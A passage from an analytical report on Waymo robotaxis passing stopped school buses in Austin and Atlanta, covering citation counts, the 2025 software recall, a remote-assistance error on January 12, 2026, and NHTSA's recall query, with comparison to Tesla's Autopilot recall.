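4. If it does, the district mails a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

Each confirmed violation has gone through two rounds of human review, so it is fairly reliable evidence. The total is a minimum because the system can miss a violation and a reviewer can reject a doubtful one.

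The process catches single violations well but is slow to reveal a pattern. The district mailed more than 6,700 citations to motorists between August and late November 2025, so a dozen addressed to one company could easily go unnoticed. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Pickford said that no bus driver had told the district about Waymo cars. The district found the problem in its own footage, which it reviewed because of the Atlanta incident.

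A total given on any particular day may also leave out the most recent violations, because reports of individual cases take days to arrive. On November 20, Austin ISD (2025) wrote to Waymo that it had learned of three more violations since November 18, although the last of the 19 it had counted took place on November 14. Those three therefore took at least four days to reach the district's lawyers.

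Atlanta's police also review camera footage and mail notices to Waymo, but under a policy that took effect in May 2025, an officer who sees a violation in person writes a report instead of a citation. The city's courts cannot process ordinary traffic citations for driverless cars, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

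NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but it does not appear to cover a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In its December 2025 request to Waymo, NHTSA (2025) asked for video of the moments before contact with a "crash partner" for incidents reportable under the order, and video of the possible traffic violation for other incidents.

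When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA also investigated the Atlanta school bus incident, but it learned of that one from the media.

A commentary in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution notes that not every school system has stop-arm cameras. Without them, a pass may leave no public record unless a witness films it or an officer reports it. Waymo may still know about it from its own monitoring, as it did with the uncited event of September 22.

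### Austin's cases by date

The table groups the Austin cases by when they occurred relative to the repair's rollout. The last two totals are inferred from the dates, because the district has not published a numbered list that extends past January.

| Period | Date | What happened | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | August 19 to November 5, 2025 | 14 violations, 12 of them recorded by October 29 | 14 |
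| During the rollout | November 5 to 14 | Five violations, including one in north Austin on November 12 and one on South First Street on November 14 | 19 |
| After the rollout | December 1 | A car passes a bus that has been stopped for nearly a minute | 20 |
| | December 11 | A car passes a bus with its stop arm out | 21 |
| | December 12 or 13 | A car passes a bus with its stop arm out | 22 |
| | December 19 | A car passes as a child prepares to cross the street to the bus | 23 |
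| | January 12, 2026 | A car passes on East Oltorf Street after a remote worker's wrong answer | 24 |
| | January 14 | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route | 25 |
| | March 25 | A car passes while children are loading or unloading | 26 |

All five violations after Waymo's November 5 letter of assurance happened during the rollout, because the district's videos end on November 14. They are weak evidence that the repair failed, unless Waymo's records, which NHTSA has requested, show that the cars involved already had the new software.

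By Waymo's account, every affected car had the repair by the time of the seven later cases, so the repair did not end the violations. These cases do not establish whether the specific fault Waymo had diagnosed remained, and only the January 12 pass has a public explanation.

The few known details of the December videos suggest more than one kind of failure. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* describes a car that slowed without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed, which resembles the behavior the repair was meant to end. *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*, thevergetoday's copy of an article from The Verge, describes the car in the December 19 case as "breezing through" the opposite lane, which sounds more like a car that never reacted to the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transportation department, said that Waymo's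 cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some do not stop at all. A driver may leave a stop sign once the way is clear, so a car that applied the same rule to a school bus would leave too early even if it had detected the bus.

Several of the dates conflict:

- **December 12 or 13.** FOX 7 Austin gives December 13 for a case that Particle.news places on December 12. The 13th was a Saturday, when few school buses run, so the 12th is more likely.
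- **December 19 or January 19.** The copied Verge article dates the "breezing" video to January 19. Blad describes almost the same scene and dates it to December 19. January 19, 2026, was Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday on which schools normally close, so the January date is probably a slip.
- **November 17 or December 11.** Particle.news also has Waymo completing its fix on December 11. If that were correct, the December 1 pass would have come before the repair was complete. But Waymo's filing with NHTSA gives November 17, and December 11 is the day the agency made the recall public.

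The total rose past 24, though many reports still use that figure. The district confirmed 24 in a statement on January 14, the same day as the pass involving the special-needs bus. The NTSB later listed that pass among the incidents the district had reported, but the statement almost certainly left it out because footage takes days to process. In March 2026 Pickford told The Texas Tribune that the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo since August, which is consistent with one more case. Blad's figure of 23, from late January, seems to come from a count made before the January 12 pass.

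The March 25 pass came after Pickford's figure. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added the pass to its existing investigation. News Radio KLBJ's *NTSB Looking Into Another Report of Waymo Taxi Illegally Passing AISD Bus* gives the same date and says the school district reported the pass. Both outlets say only that the district had reported more than 20 violations, and neither updates the total.

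The fines give a rough check on the count. Particle.news reports that Waymo had paid about $7,200, which matches 24 citations at $300 each. Pickford said Waymo had paid every ticket on time, which he took as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing. On October 29, the district's lawyers had asked Waymo for $2,100 in outstanding fines, equal to seven citations, but these may not yet have been overdue. Payment proves only that someone at the company had processed the tickets. The recall filing is better evidence of what Waymo's safety staff knew, because it discusses citations going back to September 25.

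### The December data collection

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered to let Waymo use the district's buses and a parking lot to test its software further. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh told School Transportation News that his staff had done everything Waymo asked. The Texas Tribune says the apparent aim was to make the cars better at recognizing and responding to school bus signals.

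"The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said in January. The district lists four violations between December 11 and January 12, so the session may have taken place after the first of these, or he may have been speaking imprecisely.

Those violations are weak evidence that the session failed, because new recordings can't change how a fleet drives until engineers have labeled them, used them to adjust the software, tested the result and installed it on the cars. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned. No public information shows whether or when the data led to an update.

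There are better reasons to expect only a modest benefit from the parking-lot session. Buses from several manufacturers would help the software learn how lamps and stop arms vary, but four hours in one lot can cover only a few of the combinations of light, weather and traffic that a car encounters on the street. A planned session is also unlikely to reproduce the difficulties of a real stop, such as other drivers passing the bus or a child arriving late. And if Missy Cummings is right that Waymo has moved towards end-to-end learning, its engineers cannot simply write a rule for each new lamp they record.

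The session would have been more useful as a test in which the cars approached each bus many times and someone counted how often they stayed stopped. Neither Waymo nor the district has published results from such a test.

### Atlanta and other cities

Atlanta's public schools had reported six violations when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution examined the videos in December 2025. In at least three, a Waymo car crossed a double yellow line to go around a bus. In the others, the car slowed or stopped briefly and then continued. All six happened before Waymo had finished the repair, the most recent on November 11.

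By late January the school system's count had risen to nine, according to Blad. The three additional cases have no public dates. They may have happened after November 17, and so after the repair, or the schools may have been late to find them in older footage.

The Journal-Constitution also reports that Waymo launched a limited number of cars in Atlanta in June 2024 and expanded by early 2025, so the summer start that Axios gives may refer only to public rides. This makes it more plausible that one of the city's violations took place in May 2025, before the August software.

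Axios reports that Atlanta's schools also told their bus drivers to make sure a Waymo car had come to a complete stop before opening the bus doors. This may protect children who are about to get off, but it protects them less if the car stops and then starts moving again, as several did.

Few violations have been reported elsewhere. The school district in DeKalb County, which includes part of Waymo's Atlanta service area, said it had received no similar reports. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week for Blad's article that it had no documented violations around its buses, and other districts did not respond. Los Angeles may have fewer violations partly because California does not require oncoming traffic to stop for a school bus on a four-lane street. In late February 2026, Waymo began deploying its cars in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston, where the stricter Texas rule applies.

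The vast majority of the public cases come from two school systems with cameras and a police force that reviews the footage. This may reflect where the cameras are as much as where the violations happen.

### Why the published totals differ

Most of the published figures are compatible once it is clear what each one counts:

| Figure | Source of the count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Austin's school district | Violations on camera, August 19 to November 14, 2025 |
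| 24 | Austin's school district | Violations on camera up to January 12, 2026 |
| 25 | Austin's school district police | Tickets to Waymo from August 2025 to early March 2026 |
| 12 | Waymo | Citations it linked to the August fault, September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| 6 | Atlanta's public schools | Violations from May to November 11, 2025 |
| 9 | Atlanta's public schools | Violations from May 2025 to late January 2026 |
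| 8 | NHTSA | Citations from the Austin district, with no period given in public accounts |

Austin's cameras had recorded 12 violations by the time the district wrote to Waymo on October 29. Waymo's recall filing also includes 12 citations, but these run until November 14, so at least one of them cannot be among the district's 12.

Bot Mutiny, which read NHTSA's November 2026 document, reports that the document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district under "other" incidents and withholds the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The eight citations cannot be everything NHTSA had received from Austin, because its public file includes the district's letter about 19 violations. The agency may have listed only citations from after the repair. A count of eight would then be close to the seven cases with public dates and would imply at least one more.

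NHTSA said that most of the incidents it identified came after November 17, but the public figures suggest the opposite. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations before that date and at most ten after it, counting seven in Austin and the three undated cases in Atlanta. If NHTSA counted all 25 early violations, it would need at least 26 later ones for a majority, which is 16 more than the two school systems have made public.

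NHTSA may have used a narrower list of early cases, perhaps leaving out those that Waymo did not connect with the fault. It probably also has incidents from Waymo that no school district recorded. NHTSA asked about any pass of a bus that was loading or unloading, or whose stop arm had only begun to extend, so its request covered more than citable violations. The request covered incidents only up to December 3, 2025, just over two weeks after the repair, so the agency must have obtained much of its later evidence another way. Without the confidential counts, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell how large the majority is or how serious the additional incidents were.

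News coverage of the recall query has made the order of events harder to follow. The Reuters story in Claims Journal and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) both give 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) also gives 19 and attributes it to correspondence in the federal file, which is the district's letter from a year earlier. The figures are correct for the dates they cover, and all 25 violations happened before Waymo had finished the repair, but a reader could easily take them for violations that happened despite it.

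### Waymo's statement about citations since March

When NHTSA announced the query in November 2026, Waymo told Reuters and TechCrunch that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not verify the claim. The latest dated case in the public record is the March 25 pass, so the claim is consistent with that record if "since March" means after the end of that month.

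Seven months without a citation would be a marked change from the previous autumn, especially in Austin, where every bus has cameras. But summer vacation accounts for more than two of those months, and the statement covers only citations, which leaves out passes that no camera recorded, any that an Atlanta officer wrote up in a report, and any that Waymo found through its own monitoring. Waymo could make the claim much stronger by publishing how many passes its monitoring detected over the same period.

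Even if the violations did stop in March, the November repair is unlikely to be the whole reason. Cars that already had the repair passed at least seven stopped buses in Austin between December and March. A later change, such as another software update or new instructions for remote workers, would better explain an improvement that began in the spring.

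## When a remote human gave the wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and passed it only after a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. The software fault that Waymo diagnosed in October 2025 may not have contributed.

### How remote assistance works

A Waymo car has to request remote help because nobody monitors it in case it needs some. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated February 17, 2026, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, says that a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation and might benefit from more context. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed. The request goes to a free worker certified for that type of question, who answers it and then waits in a pool for a request from another car.

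Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes what the worker sees: live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker can rewind the feeds. In most exchanges, the car sends a question and the worker answers it. For example, the question may be which lane a set of oddly arranged traffic cones closes. A worker can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. Some workers have wider duties. After a Waymo car struck the child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

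Workers take seconds to answer on average, including the time spent looking at the scene. McNamara says the car usually resolves the question itself before anyone replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 workers are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes of worker time per ride, including idle time, so the average ride cannot involve much human help. Waymo would not tell Markey how often its cars request help.

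A remote worker's reply gives the software a fact or a suggestion, which the software can use or reject. McNamara mentions a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and says Waymo checks with every software release that its cars reject unsafe paths. Workers cannot steer the cars in traffic. The closest they come to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

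Waymo therefore holds that the ADS remains responsible for the driving throughout. This describes how the software and the human divide the work. It does not reduce the responsibility of the company, which owns the car, writes the software and sets the workers' rules. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together. The January incident supports that view, because a car that had stopped correctly made an illegal pass after it requested remote assistance.

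### The incident on East Oltorf Street

The NTSB reconstructed the incident in a preliminary report on March 3, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m. a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was heading east in the left through lane. The report gives these events:

1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
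3. The Waymo car sent its prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane.
5. A remote worker in Novi answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
7. The vehicle behind the Waymo car followed it.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone.

Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing traffic prompted the car to ask the remote human. The NTSB describes the traffic before the question but does not say the traffic caused it. The difference matters for the repair because, if other drivers' violations can lead a car to recheck a correct decision to stop, the problem will recur on busy roads, where many people pass school buses.

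School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the evidence. The NTSB has established that a human gave a wrong answer but has not yet determined the probable cause, which could include how Waymo designed the question or how the software responded to the answer.

### Possible reasons for the wrong answer

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that the worker did not think it was a school bus, or recognized the bus but missed the lights and stop arms. It is also unclear whether the worker knew that a "No" would send the car forward. Two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, would have been harder to misread.

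The worker may also have had a poor view. The three westbound vehicles passed between the car and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. The car was facing east less than an hour after sunrise, so low sun may have shone into its cameras. A worker who was unsure could have rewound the video, but Waymo measures its workers on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them some reason to be quick. Or the worker may have seen other drivers going past and assumed that the bus was not loading. The NTSB has not said whether any of this happened.

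Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been investigating remote assistance since early February. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he was concerned partly about overseas workers, and that Waymo's Mauricio Peña told a Senate hearing that some were in the Philippines. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies, Markey's office asks whether the worker in the January incident had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delayed the video.

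Neither the worker's location nor the connection delay seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The worker was in Michigan, and McNamara says Waymo requires its workers to keep a valid license. He puts the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for US centers and 250 for those abroad. That delay could matter if a person were steering, but it can hardly explain a wrong answer about a bus that had been standing while several vehicles passed. A frozen video feed could explain it, and the NTSB has not ruled that out.

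Under Waymo's general policy, workers who make mistakes lose their certification at once and must take remedial training before they answer live requests again. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the program in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry best practice. McNamara gives no figure for how often workers answer wrongly. Retraining one person will not help much if the question or camera view is misleading, because the next worker may make the same error. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says it investigates how such errors happen and may change its tools or processes as a result (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

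### Whether the car should have accepted the answer

The safeguard Waymo describes in most detail is the car's ability to refuse an unsafe path, such as one blocked by a cyclist. On East Oltorf Street the lane ahead may well have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong. The worker was wrong about a fact that determined whether the car could legally go. To catch the error, the software would have had to compare the worker's answer with its own evidence about the lights and stop arms.

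The NTSB does not say whether the software did so, or what it had detected. Waymo's cars may request confirmation even when the software has high confidence, so the prompt does not prove that it was uncertain about the signals. The software should have rejected the worker's "No" if it had clearly detected the signals. If it had not detected them, it had little evidence against the worker's answer, and the failure began with that missed detection.

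Markey's office says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That criticism is fair for advice about traffic signals. The incident is weaker evidence about whether a car would follow a suggested path into a person, since nobody was reported to be in this car's way.

One reason to let a remote human's answer release the car is that the car's own judgment may be wrong when it requests help, and help that could never change its behavior would be useless. Waiting can also block traffic. The Spokesman-Review reports that during a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent a spike of requests for help and sometimes stood longer than usual while confirming that traffic signals were out. Residents posted pictures of cars blocking intersections.

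The newsletter Changing Lanes defends remote assistance by comparing it to a taxi driver radioing a dispatcher about an ambiguous situation. The comparison is reasonable, but a taxi driver can still see the bus. If its red lights were flashing, a careful driver would stay stopped even if the dispatcher said the bus had no active signals.

The possible errors at a school bus also have very different costs. A wrong "Yes" usually delays the car until the bus leaves, while a wrong "No" can send it past a child who is crossing. It would make sense to require more evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes". The NTSB has not yet recommended a rule, and Waymo has not announced one. The options below, and the judgments about them, are analysis based on the preliminary report:

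| Possible rule | Would it have held the car on January 12? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the bus moves off or the car sees its signals go out | Yes | A car could wait a long time for a parked or broken-down bus |
| Require a second worker to confirm any "No" | Only if the second worker noticed the signals | Both workers may be misled by the same video |
| Reject a "No" while the software detects a stop arm | Only if the software had detected one | A false detection could strand the car |
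| Ask separately about the bus, the lights and the stop arms | Possibly | The worker needs more time and can still be wrong |

The best default is for the car to wait until the bus moves off. Texas law lets a driver go at that point, and a car's sensors can detect a large vehicle pulling away more easily than a lamp that has stopped flashing. The wait would normally be short. If the bus still had not moved after several minutes, the car could send the question to two remote workers and go only if both said the signals were off.

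A second opinion would be less useful on its own, because glare or a passing truck could hide the same stop arm from both workers. If each wrongly answered "No" once in 100 cases, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but more often if they tended to miss the same stop arms. The second worker should at least answer without seeing the first reply, and should have to watch several seconds of earlier video.

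### The NTSB investigation and Waymo's response

The NTSB opened its investigation, HWY26FH007, in January 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Peña welcoming it as an opportunity to provide "transparent insights" into the company's approach to safety.

Waymo was less open with Markey. On February 3 he asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. McNamara replied two weeks later, five weeks after the East Oltorf incident, that details of individual incidents were confidential business information and unsuitable for a letter that might be published. The NTSB made the worker's answer public on March 3. NTSB rules restrict what a party to an investigation may disclose and might also have prevented Waymo from discussing the case, but the reasons McNamara gave were competitive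 harm and national security.

The NTSB has not said whether a remote worker was also involved in the March 25 pass. Its public investigation page gives no probable cause or safety recommendations. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report will take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between January 2027 and January 2028.

After the preliminary report, Waymo said it was cooperating with the NTSB and working with the Austin district on tests of stop-arm lighting. Better recognition of the lights could reduce how often cars need help from remote workers. Waymo has not publicly described any change to the wording of the question those workers receive, their training, or what the car does after a "No".

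Senator Edward J. Markey's office said he planned legislation covering remote workers' locations, connection speeds and qualifications, and what companies must report. Rules on location and connection speed would probably not have prevented the January pass. Reporting rules might have revealed it sooner, but preventing a repeat also requires a standard for when a human's answer can allow a car that has stopped for a bus to proceed.

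### A cause outside the recall

In the December 2025 recall filing, Waymo attributed the violations to a planning fault and did not mention remote workers. The repair makes staying stopped a higher priority only when a bus has active signals, so that priority may never apply if the software accepts a remote worker's statement that there are none. In that case, the repair could have worked as Waymo described it to NHTSA and still have failed to stop the car on January 12.

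The repair may even have made the workers' answers more important, because a car that would previously have driven on to clear the way might now stay where it is and ask for help. No public evidence shows that requests about school buses increased after November 17, but Waymo could check, because McNamara says it logs every exchange between a worker and a car. The logs would also show whether a human answer preceded any of the other passes after the repair. A remote answer could plausibly explain why some cars stopped, waited and then went, but it is unlikely to explain why others never slowed down.

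Waymo did not specify the enhancements in the November release, which could have included changes to the questions that cars send. If so, those changes did not prevent the January pass. NHTSA's recall query covers the causes of the incidents, according to Reuters, so it can include remote assistance.

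## How the recall query works and what it asks

NHTSA opened RQ26006 to determine whether the November 2025 software update was an adequate remedy and what caused the incidents that came after it. If the update fixed the fault that Waymo reported, but the cars kept passing stopped school buses for another reason, the remedy was adequate and the cars may still have a safety defect.

### The opening of the query

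NHTSA's opening document refers to "a large number of reported incidents" in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, according to Bot Mutiny. The agency identified these incidents during its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, and most happened after November 17, 2025. This share doesn't measure how often Waymo cars commit violations.

The agency then closed PE25013, which had lasted almost 13 months, without clearing Waymo. It moved the evaluation's unanswered questions into the recall query, a type of investigation meant for recalls that may have been inadequate.

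NHTSA withheld both the manufacturer's count and the total from the opening document's table of reports. With the total, a reader could find the manufacturer's count by subtracting the other entries.

The hidden count may also be hard to compare with the school districts' figures. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for complaints, field reports, citations and similar items, and told it to count multiple reports of the same incident separately. A pass that led to both a complaint and a citation would appear twice in Waymo's answers. It is unclear whether NHTSA used the same method in the query's table.

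### The number of vehicles

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the recall it examines covered. Other counts from the same period are higher than both. For example, InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that Waymo had 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system in June 2026.

| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 17, 2025 | About 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate of the fifth-generation fleet when it opened PE25013 |
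| December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation systems in the school bus recall |
| May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems in the flooded-road recall |
| June 17, 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars in the freeway construction recall |
| November 6, 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles in the recall query |
| November 30, 2026 | 4,488 | Waymo's whole driverless fleet |

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall. No public account explains the difference, so it is not a sign that NHTSA has cleared any of the recalled cars. St-Pierre says the query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. That fits the June count of 3,871 vehicles, which would make the share about 75%, better than the November count of 4,488, which would make it about 65%.

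### How a query differs from other investigations

ODI usually investigates a suspected defect in two formal stages. In a preliminary evaluation, it collects complaints, company records and other early evidence, and decides whether to investigate further. In an engineering analysis, it studies how often the failure happens, what causes it and how dangerous it is, sometimes with its own inspections and tests. Either stage can end with a recall. Waymo filed its recall during the first stage, and NHTSA then opened the recall query without an engineering analysis.

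A recall query starts from a defect that the manufacturer has already declared. NHTSA asks whether the recall covered everything it should have and whether the remedy works. It does not have to prove that Waymo's August 2025 software was defective, because Waymo conceded this in its Part 573 report. If the later incidents had a different cause, however, NHTSA might have to establish a second defect.

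Title 49 of the US Code gives these powers to the Secretary of Transportation, and NHTSA exercises them on the Secretary's behalf.

- **Section 30118** requires a manufacturer to give notice of a defect once it decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. It also lets NHTSA reach that decision itself and order a recall.
- **Section 30119** sets out what a recall notice must contain and how the manufacturer must send it.
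- **Section 30120** requires a free remedy. NHTSA can hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has reasonably met this duty and, if it has not, order specific action.
- **Section 30166** lets NHTSA investigate, inspect, and demand records and reports.

Sections 30118 and 30120 create separate duties, so Waymo could have met one and failed the other, either by describing the defect too narrowly or by supplying a poor remedy.

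### What NHTSA can make Waymo hand over

In a letter dated December 3, 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo 12 requests for information under section 30166 and gave the company 48 days to answer (NHTSA, 2025). If Waymo needs more time, it must ask at least five business days before the deadline and still send whatever it has on time.

| Evidence requested | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Each car's first day on public roads, the places and conditions in which it drives, and how many stopped school buses it has encountered | How many opportunities the cars had to pass a bus |
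| The time, location and exact software version for each incident | Whether the car already had the November repair |
| Video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, with the car's planned path and predictions | Whether the car yielded, and what it expected the bus to do |
| The time of any request for remote assistance, and video of the assistance | Whether a human answer preceded the pass |
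| Waymo's account of the causes and contributing factors in each incident | Whether one fault explains them all |
| Every relevant test or simulation, with its criteria and findings | What Waymo meant by "successful validation" |
| Procedures for restricting or grounding the fleet | When Waymo considers a problem serious enough to limit service |

NHTSA also asked when a Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus, whether this varies by location, and whether Waymo believes its general approach complies with every applicable law. A car that used one rule in every state would wait needlessly in some states or break the law in others, so Waymo's answers could reveal a fault that no single video would show.

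NHTSA also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident. If most reports came from school cameras, Waymo's own monitoring was probably missing passes in cities without such cameras.

NHTSA asked for the total number of school bus encounters each car has had to date. That total cannot show how many happened before and after the repair, or under each software version. To compare those periods, the agency would also need the dates of the encounters.

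The letter is also too old to resolve the query's main questions, because its requests for individual incidents stop at December 3, 2025. NHTSA can send a new request for RQ26006, and Waymo has said it will answer the agency's questions, according to St-Pierre.

The penalties in the letter are for withholding information, not for passing school buses. A company that fails to answer completely, accurately and on time may owe as much as $27,874 a day for each violation, and the law caps the total for a connected series at $139,356,994. A single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum. NHTSA can also seek a court order, which may worry a company more than the daily penalty. Failing to provide a required recall or remedy is a different violation, which the statute counts separately for each vehicle.

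### What is public of Waymo's answers

Waymo's answers to the December 2025 letter do not appear to be public. Waymo also withheld answers from the public in PE26001, the separate investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a Santa Monica school. The public copy of that response reproduces NHTSA's questions with blank spaces where the answers should be.

A company that wants NHTSA to keep information confidential must send a letter justifying the request, a certificate, and a redacted version for the public. NHTSA told Waymo that it does not treat the justification and certificate as confidential, so both should be available. They could at least show what kinds of information Waymo withheld and what harm it expects from disclosure.

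There are good reasons to protect some of the material. Detailed renderings of what a car detects and predicts could help Waymo's competitors, and raw video may show children. Those reasons apply less strongly to monthly incident totals, which would reveal little about how the software works and would let school districts check NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents came after the repair.

### Three possible findings

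Waymo's recall report, published by NHTSA, describes the defect partly by the car's behavior (it yielded to a school bus and then moved off too early) and partly by the cause (it mistakenly calculated that it was in the way). NHTSA could reach three findings, depending partly on which description it applies to the later incidents.

**The remedy may have failed to fix the stated fault.** If so, a repaired car yielded to a bus, wrongly calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle, and drove on as before. Waymo's internal records could show this directly because they would contain the calculation and the software version. The December 2025 pass in which a car slowed while an adult and a child crossed may be an example, but the video cannot show what the software calculated. This finding would call for a better remedy for the same defect.

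NHTSA could find that the remedy worked but that the recall defined the defect too narrowly. Cases in which a car never reacted to a bus would support this finding, since they match neither the behavior nor the cause in Waymo's report. The January 12 pass on East Oltorf Street also supports it, because the car behaved as the report describes but did so after a remote worker's wrong answer, not from the stated cause. If NHTSA defines the defect by the behavior, the recall left it partly unrepaired, but if NHTSA defines it by the cause, the wrong answer was a separate problem that the recall never addressed.

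NHTSA's December 2025 letter defined the system under investigation as including hardware, software, data and related systems "on or off the vehicle". This definition could include the screens and procedures that remote workers use, so NHTSA may be able to investigate that problem. Waymo's recall, by contrast, covered the software in the cars.

**A later release may have introduced a new fault.** The recalled fault came from an update, so a later update could have caused another. A fault in a later version would fall outside the existing recall and require a new one, even if the original remedy had worked. NHTSA could look for a rise in incidents soon after a particular release. This explanation is harder to apply to the December 1 pass in Austin, because Waymo would have had to install another release in the two weeks after the repair.

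Different incidents may support different findings. For now, the public evidence favors the second, mainly because of the January 12 pass. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether that pass was typical.

### How the query can end

NHTSA could close the query without further action if it found the remedy adequate and saw no other defect. It could also close the query if it concluded that later updates had ended the problem, especially if Waymo's records confirmed that the cars had not passed stopped school buses after March. Closing it for that reason would not settle whether Waymo should have reported those updates as part of a recall.

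An earlier Waymo investigation shows that similar behavior can recur after NHTSA closes a case. Asianet Newsable (2025) reports that NHTSA opened that investigation in May 2024 over unexpected driving behavior, including cars entering construction zones, and closed it in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls. Less than a year later, Waymo recalled its fifth-generation cars because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. The causes may have been different, but a passenger would have seen much the same behavior.

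The query could also lead to a new or wider recall. NHTSA could press Waymo to file one, or Waymo could decide to do so on its own before the query ends. Waymo has already filed two recalls for similar behavior within six months: the freeway recall of June 2026 and one over robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes, which Rivers reported on November 30. In a second school bus recall, Waymo would have to describe the additional defect and identify the software or equipment affected. The recall would also put a new remedy on record, and NHTSA could judge later incidents against it.

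If Waymo refused, NHTSA could begin a formal process by announcing an initial decision that a defect exists and letting the company present evidence and arguments against it. NHTSA could then make a final decision and order a recall, which Waymo could challenge in court. If they disagreed only about the remedy, NHTSA could hold a hearing under section 30120 instead.

Waymo could reasonably argue that a few passes with unrelated causes are not a defect, since any driver makes mistakes and a recall for each one would be impractical. NHTSA could answer that Waymo operates one automated driving system across its fleet and is responsible for making it obey a basic safety rule, even if engineers trace each failure to a different step. The argument for a wider recall would be stronger if several incidents involved the same kind of failure.

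Updates also make the remedy difficult to judge. By the time NHTSA opened the query, the November 2025 software was almost a year old, and Waymo has probably replaced it several times. The agency may therefore be assessing a remedy that no car still uses, alongside newer software that no school bus recall covers. St-Pierre reports that Waymo supports further discussion of recall procedures for automated vehicles whose software can change, but the company has not publicly proposed a specific procedure. A useful procedure would require Waymo to tell NHTSA whenever a later release changed a recall remedy.

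### The query into Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA faced several of these problems in RQ24009, its query into Tesla's software recall for Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that combines cruise control and steering. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so a human has to watch the road at all times. In an engineering analysis, EA22002, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role.

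Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, for every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse and sent out an over-the-air update with more warnings and alerts. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla made clear it disagreed with NHTSA's findings but carried out the recall anyway. This avoided a formal dispute over whether Autopilot had a defect, but Tesla still faced one over whether the update worked.

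In April 2024 NHTSA closed its engineering analysis of Tesla and opened a recall query at the same time, much as it later closed PE25013 and opened RQ26006 for Waymo. It opened the Tesla query less than five months after the recall filing, compared with almost 11 months for Waymo.

NHTSA had three kinds of evidence against Tesla's remedy:

1. **Crashes after the update.** In a preliminary analysis, NHTSA counted 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In five of them, the driver had inadvertently overridden the steering, which switched off automatic steering but left cruise control on.
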